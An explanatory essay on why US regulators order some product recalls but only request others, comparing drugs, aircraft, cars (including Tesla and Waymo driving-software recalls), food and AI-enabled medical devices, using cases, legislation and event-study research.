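In July 2025 a company openly refused an FDA request, even though the agency had stronger powers. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. Two teenage patients who could no longer walk had died of liver failure earlier in the year, and in June the company had stopped shipping it for patients who could not walk. A third person then died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy.

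On July 18 the FDA announced that it had asked Sarepta to suspend all distribution of Elevidys, and it halted trials of several of the company's other gene therapies. Sarepta refused to stop shipping, which the Associated Press called a "highly unusual move". The company said its data showed no new danger for patients who could still walk (Myshko, 2025, *FDA Wants Elevidys Off the Market. Sarepta Said No*). Sarepta (2025) complained that news reports had wrongly linked the third death to Elevidys, and described the FDA's request as informal.

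Sarepta's refusal lasted three days. On July 21 the company announced that it would pause shipments from the next day (Becker's Hospital Review, *Sarepta reverses course, halts gene therapy shipments following FDA request*, 2025). Its chief executive said it was important to keep a "positive working relationship" with the FDA (Beaney, *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*, 2025).

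Because Elevidys is a biological product, the FDA could have ordered Sarepta to recall any batch or other quantity that presented an imminent or substantial hazard. A recall would have had limited use, since patients receive the treatment once, by infusion, and it cannot be removed afterwards. The FDA's power over the licence was more relevant. The agency can suspend a biological product's licence immediately if it has reasonable grounds to revoke it and sees a danger to health, and can revoke the licence permanently after offering a hearing.

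So the FDA's request to Sarepta differed from its request to Amgen. If Sarepta had refused, the agency could have stopped shipments within days, as long as it was willing to defend its finding of danger. It could also hold up the company's future products, as it had just done by halting the trials. The case gives some support to the idea that holding a power in reserve is enough to make a company comply, although it can't show which of these powers persuaded Sarepta.

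The outcome also suggests that an immediate order would have been too broad. Within ten days the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk, after investigators concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment. The hold continued for other patients (AABB, *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation*, 2025). In November 2025 the FDA limited the approval to patients who can walk and added its most prominent kind of warning, about liver failure.

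### Attempts to extend the power

Members of Congress have been trying for years to let the FDA order recalls of all drugs. *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products* (Burrows, 2010), a report for Congress, lists bills from 2009 and 2010 that would have extended recall power to food and other products, including one specifically about drug safety. Congress granted the power for food soon afterwards. In 2012, when Congress renewed the fees that drug companies pay for FDA reviews, supporters tried to add a recall power for drugs, but the final law gave the agency only the lesser power to detain suspect drugs during inspections.

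Representative Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut introduced the Recall Unsafe Drugs Act in February 2017, during the dispute over Hyland's. She objected that without it the FDA would have to go through an "arduous legal process". Brennan reports that the consumer group Public Citizen supported the bill and said most people would be shocked to learn that the FDA could order recalls of devices and vaccines but not of ordinary medicines. In 2018, Congress passed only the narrower power over controlled substances.

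The FDA asked for the wider power in its fiscal 2025 budget request, arguing that it would remove dangerous drugs faster when companies delayed or refused a recall. *FDA's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* (Karst, 2026) lists 27 proposals, but a general recall power over drugs is no longer among them. The closest would let the agency pull products if companies failed to report where their active ingredients came from. Another would give it more power to act against fraudulent data, which might have helped with Tavneos.

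Those who prefer the present system argue that cooperation works better than orders. Burrows records that the FDA once agreed, calling cooperation with industry the "quickest and most reliable method" of removing dangerous products. Companies already agree to most requests, and they hold the shipping records that any recall needs. Officials with the power to order recalls may also order them by mistake. In 2008, investigators of a salmonella outbreak at first suspected tomatoes, but the main source turned out to be hot peppers.

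Mistakenly recalling a drug can be worse, because patients may have no substitute. At the hearing where Cavazzoni spoke, members cited a survey that found more than 323 drugs in short supply. The risk of shortages is a good reason to make officials weigh the danger of a recall against the danger of the drug, but a weaker reason to deny them the power to order recalls, since they already face the same choice when deciding whether to request one. The 2018 law already requires this weighing for controlled substances.

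Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced the latest bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026), in March 2026. The bill is about a page long and replaces "controlled substance" with "drug" throughout the law on controlled substances. The FDA could then order any drug company to stop distributing a drug if it found a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. It would hold the hearing within 10 days after the order instead of before it.

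That change of sequence would matter more than the word "recall". The FDA could probably have acted in days on the eye drops and the teething tablets. It could at least have tried to do the same with Tavneos by citing the deaths from liver injury, though Amgen would have replied that removing the drug would hurt patients more. The bill would have made little difference to Makena or the Concerta generic, because the main complaint about each was that it did not work well enough.

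A bill with the same title had died when the previous Congress ended in January 2025, according to BillTrack50. Dexter's bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day she introduced it, and CongressDocket's *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026) showed no further action by June. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Supporters may do better in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, told Cavazzoni in 2024 that he couldn't understand why the FDA lacked the power.

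## Why aircraft are grounded by order and drugs recalled by request

Supporters and critics of the recall argument first disagree over whether a recall power must be mandatory to influence what firms launch. American practice seems to support both sides, because regulators order airlines to ground aircraft but ask most drug companies to recall drugs.

| | Aircraft | Most drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Everyone who operates the type | Nobody: the company can refuse |
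| Legal test | An unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design | For a formal request, a risk of illness, injury or gross deception, and an urgent need to act |
| Speed | Immediate in an emergency | Days to years, depending on the company |
| Appeal | To a court, usually while the aircraft stays on the ground | A request needs no appeal; if the FDA moves to withdraw approval, it offers a hearing while the drug stays on sale |
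| Who pays | The operator, unless the manufacturer contributes | Mainly the drug company |
| How units are traced | By the serial number and registration of each aircraft | By batch, through wholesalers and pharmacies, and seldom as far as the patient |
| How the product returns to use | The operator carries out an approved inspection or repair | The company sells a sound batch; a drug that is unsafe by design usually doesn't return |

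The FDA says the great majority of drug companies agree to a recall when asked, so requests work better than the table might suggest. But companies may agree for reasons that don't apply to other products.

### Why drug companies usually agree

Refusing a recall can still hurt a drug company, because the FDA can warn the public anyway. *The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations* (Conti, Huskamp and Berndt, 2011) examined drug companies' share prices after the agency published new safety information about their products. Prices fell by an average of 3 per cent in three days and 11 per cent in five, according to the summary quoted in Reason's *When the FDA Freaks Out About a Drug*. The companies also cut back on promoting the drugs to doctors. Share prices normally absorb public news almost at once, so the sharp fall after the third day may partly reflect other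 events.

Suppose a recall would cost a company 60, while refusing it would lead to a public warning that cost 45 in lost sales. Refusing would save only 15, and a few lawsuits could easily cost more. Anyone harmed after the FDA's request can show a jury that the company knew of the danger and kept selling. The AI Now Institute adds that such lawsuits can uncover further evidence, because the company may have to disclose internal documents. The FDA can also ask a court to have the drug seized.

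The FDA will also decide whether the company can sell its next drugs. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies make more profit from their newest products than from older ones, partly because of patents. A company that the agency thinks well of may have a better chance of getting its new drugs approved, and a shorter wait. Suppose an old drug would earn another 40 in profit, and the company has applied to sell a new one worth 500. If refusing to recall the old drug lowered the new one's chance of approval by ten percentage points, the refusal would cost the company 50 in expected profit. It would do better to give up the old drug even if nobody sued.

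Officials aren't supposed to reject a good drug because its maker was uncooperative over another one. But they have to judge how far to trust a company's data, and a company that suspected a grudge would struggle to prove it.

Share prices offer some indirect support for this explanation. *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* found that shareholders lost more when a company abandoned a drug late in clinical trials than when it withdrew one already on sale. Investors evidently placed a high value on drugs the FDA had not yet approved.

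Drug companies agree to recalls partly because they will need approvals later, which reverses the main claim of the recall argument. If products needed no approval and a regulator could only request recalls, it would have to rely on publicity and lawsuits.

Even companies that depend on the FDA sometimes fight it. Amgen refused to withdraw Tavneos, even though it will need the agency's approval for future drugs. Karst describes another drug company, Vanda, as "anything-but-shy about suing FDA", and thinks one of the agency's 2026 legislative proposals is partly a response to Vanda's lawsuits.

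Companies recall a faulty batch much more readily than they withdraw a whole drug. *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health* (Kim, 2023) describes how Bristol-Myers Squibb recalled some of its blood thinner Eliquis in 2017 after one customer complained of a mislabelled bottle.

### Companies with no approvals pending

If companies agree to recalls because they need future approvals, recall requests should be most likely to fail with companies that never apply for approval. *Despite Deadly Outbreak, FDA Cannot Recall Drugs* (Sorscher, 2017) describes several such failures among compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs, traditionally for individual patients, and do not need FDA approval for each product.

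In 2012, contaminated drugs from one of these businesses, the New England Compounding Center, caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis that killed 76 people. The FDA then inspected similar producers around the country and found unsanitary conditions at most of them, including dog hair near a room for sterile work. About 100 recalls followed.

NuVision, a Dallas producer, recalled some injectable drugs in 2013 because it could not confirm that they were sterile, but left other sterile products on the market. In May the FDA warned doctors not to use any of them, and in July it published a letter asking the company to recall them all, but the company did not. In July 2014 inspectors found several contaminated batches at the same site, now operating as Downing Labs. The company finally recalled its sterile products in October 2015, shortly after a newspaper investigation and another damaging inspection,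 and its owners agreed to close the facility. By then the FDA had issued about half a dozen requests and alerts.

Sorscher counts at least four other cases since 2013 in which producers resisted a prompt nationwide recall of all their sterile drugs. The maker of Hyland's teething tablets also refused a recall, and it too had no approval to lose. *DeLauro Celebrates FDA Mandatory Drug Recall Authority in the America COMPETES Act* (2022), from Rosa DeLauro's office, describes a foreign maker of hand sanitiser that refused in the summer of 2020 after the FDA found that its product might contain methanol, a poison. A company that had entered the American market only for the pandemic would have had little reason to worry about its future relations with the agency.

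So requests do fail where this explanation predicts, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Several of these companies were small, with few assets for a plaintiff to collect and no well-known brand to protect, so they might have refused even if they had needed approvals. Sorscher was also writing for Public Citizen, which was campaigning for a recall law and so had reason to look for refusals.

Most compounding pharmacies also seem to have given in. There were about 100 recalls and five known holdouts. The counts are not strictly comparable, since one company can carry out several recalls, but they suggest that publicity, lawsuits and the threat of seizure are enough to persuade most businesses. Future FDA approvals seem to matter most when those pressures are weak or when the company stands to lose a whole product.

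The FDA has leverage over foreign companies that want to keep exporting to the United States, because an import alert can block their next shipments until they satisfy the agency. But the eye-drop cases show that such a company may still take weeks to recall bottles it has already sold. The U.S. House of Representatives bill of March 2026 would let officials turn back any imported drug subject to an FDA order to stop distribution.

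In its 2025 budget request, the FDA asked for the power to order recalls of all drugs. It also wanted companies making drugs that need no approval to notify it at least six months before first shipping any from a factory, so that it could decide whether to inspect. It said it had found a high rate of manufacturing violations among these companies, especially on first inspections. The FDA had relatively little control over them, and its request for a check before sale suggests that it did not expect recall orders to be enough.

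### What a recall costs the company

Economists often estimate the cost of a recall with an event study, which compares a company's share price after the announcement with the price expected without it. The difference includes the cost of the recall itself and any sales and reputation that investors expect the company to lose.

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied this method to drug and car recalls in the United States. They found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of a recall, and nearly seven times as much in major car recalls. At that rate, a recall with a direct cost of $10 million would reduce a car maker's value by almost $70 million, so the company would have reason to avoid a recall even if the repair were cheap. Jarrell and Peltzman also found losses among rival car makers.

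Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, repeated the analysis of cars with somewhat different data and methods. They found a similar loss in the two days around a recall, but almost none after ten days. Most of the effect came from two short periods in the 1970s and from one company, Chrysler, which was then at risk of bankruptcy. Marcus and Bromiley doubt that such a brief loss would deter managers from making defective cars.

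The loss disappears after ten days, but this is not conclusive, because unrelated news accumulates over time and can hide a small lasting fall in the share price. The concentration on Chrysler is a more serious problem for Jarrell and Peltzman, because their average may be a poor guide to the losses of a healthy company. But the losses were also larger when Congress had tightened the law or the government had appointed regulators who favoured consumers, which fits the recall argument that the threat depends on how likely the regulator is to act.

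Marcus and Bromiley also question whether managers understand how the stock market reacts. They cite Ford's chief financial officer, who noticed that the company's shares fell on the day of its acquittal over the Pinto's fuel tank and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a large dividend cut. He concluded that the market's immediate reaction was a poor guide to the company's performance. A manager who thinks this way won't be deterred by an average loss that only economists can detect.

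In *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, Dranove and Olsen (1994) found that share prices fell across the industry after drug recalls that came just before Congress tightened the rules on drug testing in 1962. Other drugs sold as well as before, and European companies with little American business did not lose value. They infer that investors expected the recalls to lead to stricter and more expensive testing rules in the United States. In the 1970s and 1980s, when those rules were already in place, only the company recalling the drug lost value. If Dranove and Olsen are right, much of the industry's loss from a recall in the early 1960s was the expected cost of stricter approval.

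More recent studies still find losses, though they vary widely. In *New Evidence on the Effects of Food Safety Recalls on Stock Prices*, Qi and Bovay examined the most serious class of meat and poultry recalls by listed American companies between 2014 and 2024. The average loss was 1.49 per cent. Large recalls led to a loss of 2.47 per cent after 20 days, and recalls for contamination to a loss of 4 per cent after 30 days, while small recalls and labelling errors had no significant effect. At least for contaminated meat, the loss lasted well beyond the ten days that Marcus and Bromiley examined. Hartley's *Academic Work On the Stock Price Impact of Product Recalls* summarises a study of 296 recalls across several industries, which found that share prices reacted most strongly to recalls of cars and drugs.

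*Wealth effect of drug withdrawals* found heavier losses among drug companies with a lower stock market value, perhaps because they depend on fewer products. This is consistent with the compounding cases, because a business like NuVision had no listed shares that could lose value.

#### Early and late recalls

Kim studied how quickly drug companies responded to reports of side effects filed with the FDA between 2012 and 2017. She used three measures to identify the companies under most pressure to produce short-term results, including how often their earnings only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. She then compared companies selling the same drug, so differences between drugs could not explain the results.

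Companies under the most short-term pressure were 48 to 77.5 per cent less likely, depending on the measure, to recall a drug at any given time, after allowing for the number and severity of side-effect reports. Their drugs also attracted 10 to 48 per cent more of these reports. When companies did recall a drug, the shares of the fifth that were slowest to act underperformed those of the fastest fifth by about 7 percentage points over 30 days and 13 over 60.

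A report of a side effect does not prove that the drug caused it, so some of the slower companies may have been right to wait. The late recalls may also have involved worse problems, which would explain part of the fall in the companies' share prices. But if delay makes a recall more expensive, these managers were hurting shareholders to protect the next set of results. Managers who put off a recall that is already likely may also give too little weight, before a launch, to the cost of one that might come years later, although the recall argument assumes that they weigh it properly.

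### Why airlines get orders

An airline that stops flying a suspect aircraft on its own loses passengers to competitors that keep flying it. Suppose an airline would lose 10 a day if it alone grounded the aircraft, but only 6 if every airline had to, because some passengers would then wait for a seat instead of switching. If it believed its expected crash losses from the defect were 8 a day, it would keep flying without an order, but would be better off if the FAA grounded the aircraft at every airline.

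In aviation, requests made before a crash have a poor record. UPS read two of Boeing's letters about the MD-11's engine bearing and did nothing, and the DC-10 that crashed near Paris in 1974 had received only part of the recommended fix. Airlines are more willing to act after a crash, and the MD-11's operators stopped flying it before the FAA ordered them to. The order still mattered because no operator could then change its mind and resume flights without the FAA's approval.

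An order to ground aircraft is also easy to enforce. A handful of companies build all the large airliners, the authorities know who operates each aircraft, and nobody can fly one in secret. Drugs are much harder to trace. The FDA says that when a company repackages an active ingredient and sells it on, the buyer may not know who made it. Roy (2026), in *A Clear Watering Down*, reports that lawmakers removed a code identifying the factory from a Senate bill on drug labels. An order could quickly stop a company from shipping a drug, but retrieving what it had already sold would still depend on its records and on patients hearing about the recall. The power to issue mandatory orders therefore adds less for drugs than for aircraft.

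Regulators also face different pressures over aircraft and drugs. The second 737 MAX crash was widely known within hours, and officials had to explain publicly why the aircraft was still flying. Vioxx probably harmed far more people, but it did so by causing heart attacks, which are common, and no doctor could tell from a single patient that the drug was to blame. An official who is slow to act on a drug may therefore never be connected with the harm.

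A grounding is also less final than the withdrawal of a drug. A manufacturer cannot repair a drug that is harmful as designed, but airlines can usually repair an aircraft and fly it again, so they lose weeks or months of income but keep the asset.

Removing a drug may also hurt patients who have no alternative, while most passengers can find another flight. *Drug Supply Shortages* (Lyons, 2026) summarises research on supply problems reported by manufacturers between 2017 and 2021. Only 13.7 per cent of these reports were followed by a shortage, which the researchers defined as a fall of at least a third in purchases within six months. The figure for comparable drugs without a reported problem was 4.1 per cent.

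The FDA can order recalls of vaccines, medical devices and gene therapies such as Elevidys, even though some patients who need them have no good alternative. A lack of substitutes therefore can't explain why the FDA can't order recalls of most drugs. Politics explains at least part of the difference. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Would Get Mandatory Recall Authority For Drugs* reports that industry lobbyists blocked a general recall power for drugs in 2012. A House committee approved one in July 2020, and DeLauro had another included in a House bill in 2022, but neither became law. Companies that expected to agree to every recall request would have had less reason to lobby against the power, although some may have feared mistaken orders.

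## Cars and food: recall without prior approval

Drug companies have a reason to please the FDA even when it can't order a recall, because they will need its approval for their next products. Car makers and most food companies have no such reason. If fear of a recall alone makes firms seek a regulator's agreement before a launch, firms in these two industries should be doing so.

### How a car recall works

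Car makers certify their own vehicles and decide how to test them against the federal standards for things like brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA does not have to agree with the results before sales begin. The standards are public, so a company can usually work out for itself whether a car will pass.

A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so the law also allows recalls for any "defect related to motor vehicle safety". In practice that means a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, which is much harder for a company to measure in advance than whether a car meets a standard. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a company that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must tell NHTSA and the owners, even if no one has asked.

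If the company does nothing, NHTSA can investigate. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which staff review complaints and ask the company for information. It may then move to an engineering analysis, testing vehicles and studying crashes more closely. If officials still believe there is a defect, they usually press the company to recall the cars itself.

The formal process starts only if that fails. NHTSA makes an initial decision, sends the company the evidence and publishes a notice, and the company and any other interested party can argue against the decision. If the final decision goes against the company, NHTSA must order it to notify owners and remedy the defect. Section 30120 of the same code makes the remedy free to the owner and lets the company choose between repair, replacement and a refund. The company can challenge the order in court, but under the U.S. Code's *Provisional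 notification and civil actions to enforce*, NHTSA can make it warn owners in the meantime.

NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) separates recalls that the agency influenced from those it did not. The totals below include tyres, child seats and other equipment.

| Year | All recalls | Not influenced by NHTSA | Influenced by NHTSA | Influenced recalls' share of all recalled items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
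| 2008 | 780 | 492 | 288 | 44% |
| 2015 | 970 | 868 | 102 | 72% |
| 2022 | 1,050 | 1,017 | 33 | 10% |
| 2025 | 997 | 874 | 123 | 50% |

NHTSA does not count the recalls it ordered separately, because companies almost always give in before a final decision. In 2025, companies began seven out of eight recalls without the agency's influence. But the recalls it did influence covered about 128,000 items on average, seven times as many as the rest. Companies may be more willing to volunteer small recalls, or NHTSA may focus its investigations on defects that affect many vehicles.

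So car makers cooperate after a launch, though the law requires them to. It is less clear that the threat of a recall keeps doubtful cars off the market, since companies have started roughly 900 or more vehicle recalls in each of the past five years. Many of those recalls were for manufacturing errors that nobody could have found by consulting NHTSA beforehand.

The tow-truck builder's letter asking NHTSA to approve his lamps is also weaker evidence than it appears. He wrote it in 1971, and Congress did not give the agency power to order free repairs until 1974. He may have just assumed that a federal safety agency approves products.

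### Tesla's two recalls of 2023

The argument that recall power works as approval power is more plausible for driving software. In 2023 no federal standard specified how well such software had to drive, so a company had to guess what NHTSA would consider a defect. That uncertainty gave companies a reason to ask the agency before releasing software.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta could steer, brake and accelerate on city streets while the driver supervised. On January 25, 2023, NHTSA raised concerns with Tesla about the software's behaviour in four situations and asked for a recall. The software could drive through a junction late in a yellow light, stop too briefly at a stop sign, respond poorly to a change in the speed limit, or go straight from a turn-only lane.

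Tesla and NHTSA met several times over the next few days to discuss the concerns and Tesla's proposed fix. On February 7 Tesla agreed to a voluntary recall of 362,758 cars "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", as it wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). The company knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related, and of no injuries.

The remedy was a software update. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* explains that at a yellow light the car would now compare how hard it would have to brake with the time and distance it needed to clear the junction. It would slow more noticeably for stop signs, react earlier to speed-limit signs, and signal when it left a turning lane. Tesla also removed a setting that let drivers exceed the speed limit by a fixed amount, although they could still exceed it by a percentage.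 It promised to include the fix in every later release.

The second recall took far longer. It concerned Autopilot, an older system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autopilot encountered stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis in June 2022.

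Investigators examined 956 crashes. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Investigators also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to play a part. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) attributes the crashes to a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

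On December 5, 2023, almost 28 months after the investigation opened, Tesla agreed to recall 2,031,220 cars. It again declined to accept NHTSA's analysis, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The update enlarged some warnings, tightened the checks on drivers' attention, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored them.

It also offered a setting that would switch off Autopilot's steering and cruise control together if the driver nudged the wheel, so that the car slowed down noticeably. Otherwise, a nudge could switch off the steering while cruise control kept the car moving, and the driver might not realise that nobody was steering.

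#### What NHTSA found afterwards

NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation on April 25, 2024, and the same day opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. The crash rate might still have fallen, so that number alone does not show that the update failed. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage figures that would help settle the question.

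The agency's own tests raised more direct doubts. When its staff covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. The setting meant to prevent confusion was off by default in cars already on the road. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), drivers had to find it in a menu and could switch it off again, even while driving. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis lay behind the remedy.

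By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 per cent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The average for American vehicle recalls begun in 2023 was 67 per cent. Remote updates reach cars whose owners would never bring them in for repair, but they can distribute a weak fix just as efficiently.

#### Whether Tesla cleared later releases first

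The recalls did not give NHTSA control over Tesla's later releases. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks. It also released two updates outside the recall, meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turning lanes, although NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall began. In May 2024 NHTSA asked why, which suggests that Tesla had not cleared the updates with the agency. NHTSA also demanded information about updates still in development, but it had no power to block them.

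Tesla came closest to getting advance consent during the recalls, when it discussed its fixes with officials before sending them out. The company and NHTSA were in regular contact, so Tesla may also have informally consulted the agency about ordinary releases. If it did, this did not prevent further problems. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after reports of cars running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives a total of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

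Tesla's Cybercab launch is the clearest test so far of letting carmakers certify their own cars. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, robotaxis that have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Many federal standards assume that a car has these parts. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA to exempt a car from a standard, but Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab met every standard that applied to it. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit of this certification on the day of the launch. The agency will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply.

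If recall power worked as approval power, Tesla would probably have waited until the open legal question was settled. NHTSA was plainly interested, and a software update could not fix a missing steering wheel. Tesla told NHTSA what it was doing and went ahead. But it started with a small number of vehicles and planned to expand gradually, which limits what a recall could cost it. A firm that fears a recall can launch on a small scale instead of asking first, an option that the recall argument tends to leave out.

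By October, NHTSA was also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Tesla's main American rival in robotaxis, has been quicker to file recalls, but its record raises similar doubts about what recalls achieve. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Schools in Austin then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses and asked the company to suspend service while children were travelling. An NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall.

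Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service, arguing that its latest software had already improved safety. Every affected car had the new software by the time the company filed the recall papers on December 10, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A recall of this kind puts little burden on a company, because the fix is already installed and the cars stay in service.

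The problem continued. The NTSB is investigating an incident on January 12, 2026, and similar ones in Austin, including one on January 14. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after some drove into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November it filed two more recalls, one because cars could enter closed freeway lanes and the other because they did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole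 fleet.

Days before Waymo's November filings, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways and called its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three robotaxis had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed.

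Unlike NHTSA, California requires driverless-car companies to hold a permit. The state could therefore bar Waymo from one kind of road while allowing it on the rest, and Waymo now has to satisfy officials before it returns. Two federal recalls over closed freeway lanes, five months apart, had not required the company to get such approval.

### The power to recall food

Until 2011, the FDA generally had to either persuade a company to recall a dangerous food or go to court, except with infant formula. The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law on January 4 of that year, let it order recalls of the other foods it regulates.

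FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority FY 2024* gives a two-part test. There must be a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or that its label fails to declare an allergen. It must also be true that eating the food or being exposed to it will cause serious harm or death to people or animals, so food that is only stale or underweight does not qualify.

The FDA must first give the company a chance to stop distributing the food and recall it voluntarily, by a deadline the agency sets. If the company does not, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately and to tell others in the supply chain to do the same. The company can ask for an informal hearing, which must take place within two days of the order. The FDA then either orders the recall, setting a timetable and requiring progress reports, or changes or cancels its first order.

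A food company gets a hearing before a recall, as a drug company does before its drug's approval is withdrawn. But distribution of the food stops in the meantime, and the wait is two days instead of years.

The FDA issued one recall order in the first seven years it held this power. In 2018 it found salmonella in several products that Triangle Pharmanaturals made from kratom, a plant that some people take for pain or as a substitute for opioids. According to FDA (2018), the company refused to cooperate despite repeated attempts to arrange a voluntary recall. On March 30 the agency sent the formal notice and warned that it could order the company to stop distribution within 24 hours. Triangle did not answer in time and so gave up its right to a hearing. The FDA announced the recall order on April 3.

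CIDRAP's *Tainted kratom prompts first mandatory FDA food product recall* reports that the FDA had begun the mandatory recall process only twice before, and that neither case had reached an order. The power worked quickly against Triangle, which had ignored the agency. But the FDA used it when contaminated food was already on sale, and fear of a recall had evidently not led Triangle to consult anyone first.

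Congress requires the FDA to report each year on its use of the power. The *Fiscal Year 2020 Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* records no activity, and neither do the agency's reports for fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2024. The reports must count the companies that the FDA formally invited to recall a product, which is the first step in using the power, so the FDA sent no such letters in those four years.

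### Why silence is hard to interpret

Suppose the FDA discovers 100 dangerous foods in a year, asks for 100 recalls and gets them all, because every company knows that refusing would lead to an order. Now suppose that 100 dangerous foods are on sale but the FDA discovers only five. Those five companies agree to recalls for fear of lawsuits, and the other 95 products stay on the shelves. In both cases, the FDA's report to Congress will show no orders.

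Some evidence could distinguish the two cases. If the power is an effective threat, food companies should have begun agreeing to recalls faster after January 2011. Meat and poultry would make a useful comparison, because the Department of Agriculture regulates most of them and the 2011 power does not apply to the products it regulates. Researchers could also buy food at random, test it, and see how often the maker of a contaminated product had already recalled it. A low rate would mean that companies have little reason to expect detection, even if they quickly agree to recalls once the FDA contacts them.

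Neither measure would show whether companies seek the regulator's agreement before selling a product. That would take records of their earlier decisions, such as enquiries to the regulator, spending on tests, and products they dropped after a discouraging reply. Companies keep most of this private, but NHTSA publishes many of its letters interpreting the safety standards. The number of recalls that the agency influenced fell from 288 in 2008 to 33 in 2022, then rose to 123 in 2025. If companies ask because they fear a recall, their enquiries should have fallen and risen too, after allowing for new technology and changes in the standards. That pattern would be the best evidence yet for the recall argument.

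### AI medical devices

Medical devices that use AI get more review before sale than cars but less than drugs. Most reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker generally does not have to test the device on patients first. The FDA can still order a recall afterwards, so a company that skips clinical testing risks a recall.

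For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. They counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so one device could account for several events. They also recorded whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial.

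Sixty devices, or 6.3 per cent, accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Seventy-nine events, about 43 per cent, came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of manufacturer.

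The 43 per cent figure describes recall events rather than devices, and a few devices had many recalls. Lee and colleagues estimate that only 3.4 per cent of devices had a first recall within a year, and 8.2 per cent within five. Many of the devices were also new, so any later recalls had not happened yet. However, the study left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls, which would make its count too low.

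Many companies did not validate these devices, so the threat of a recall did not make them behave as though they faced a strict approval system, perhaps because a recall was unlikely. Suppose a trial costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a recall from 12 per cent to 5. The trial pays for itself only if a recall would cost the company more than about $29 million, and a recall may cost much less than that if the maker can correct the software remotely.

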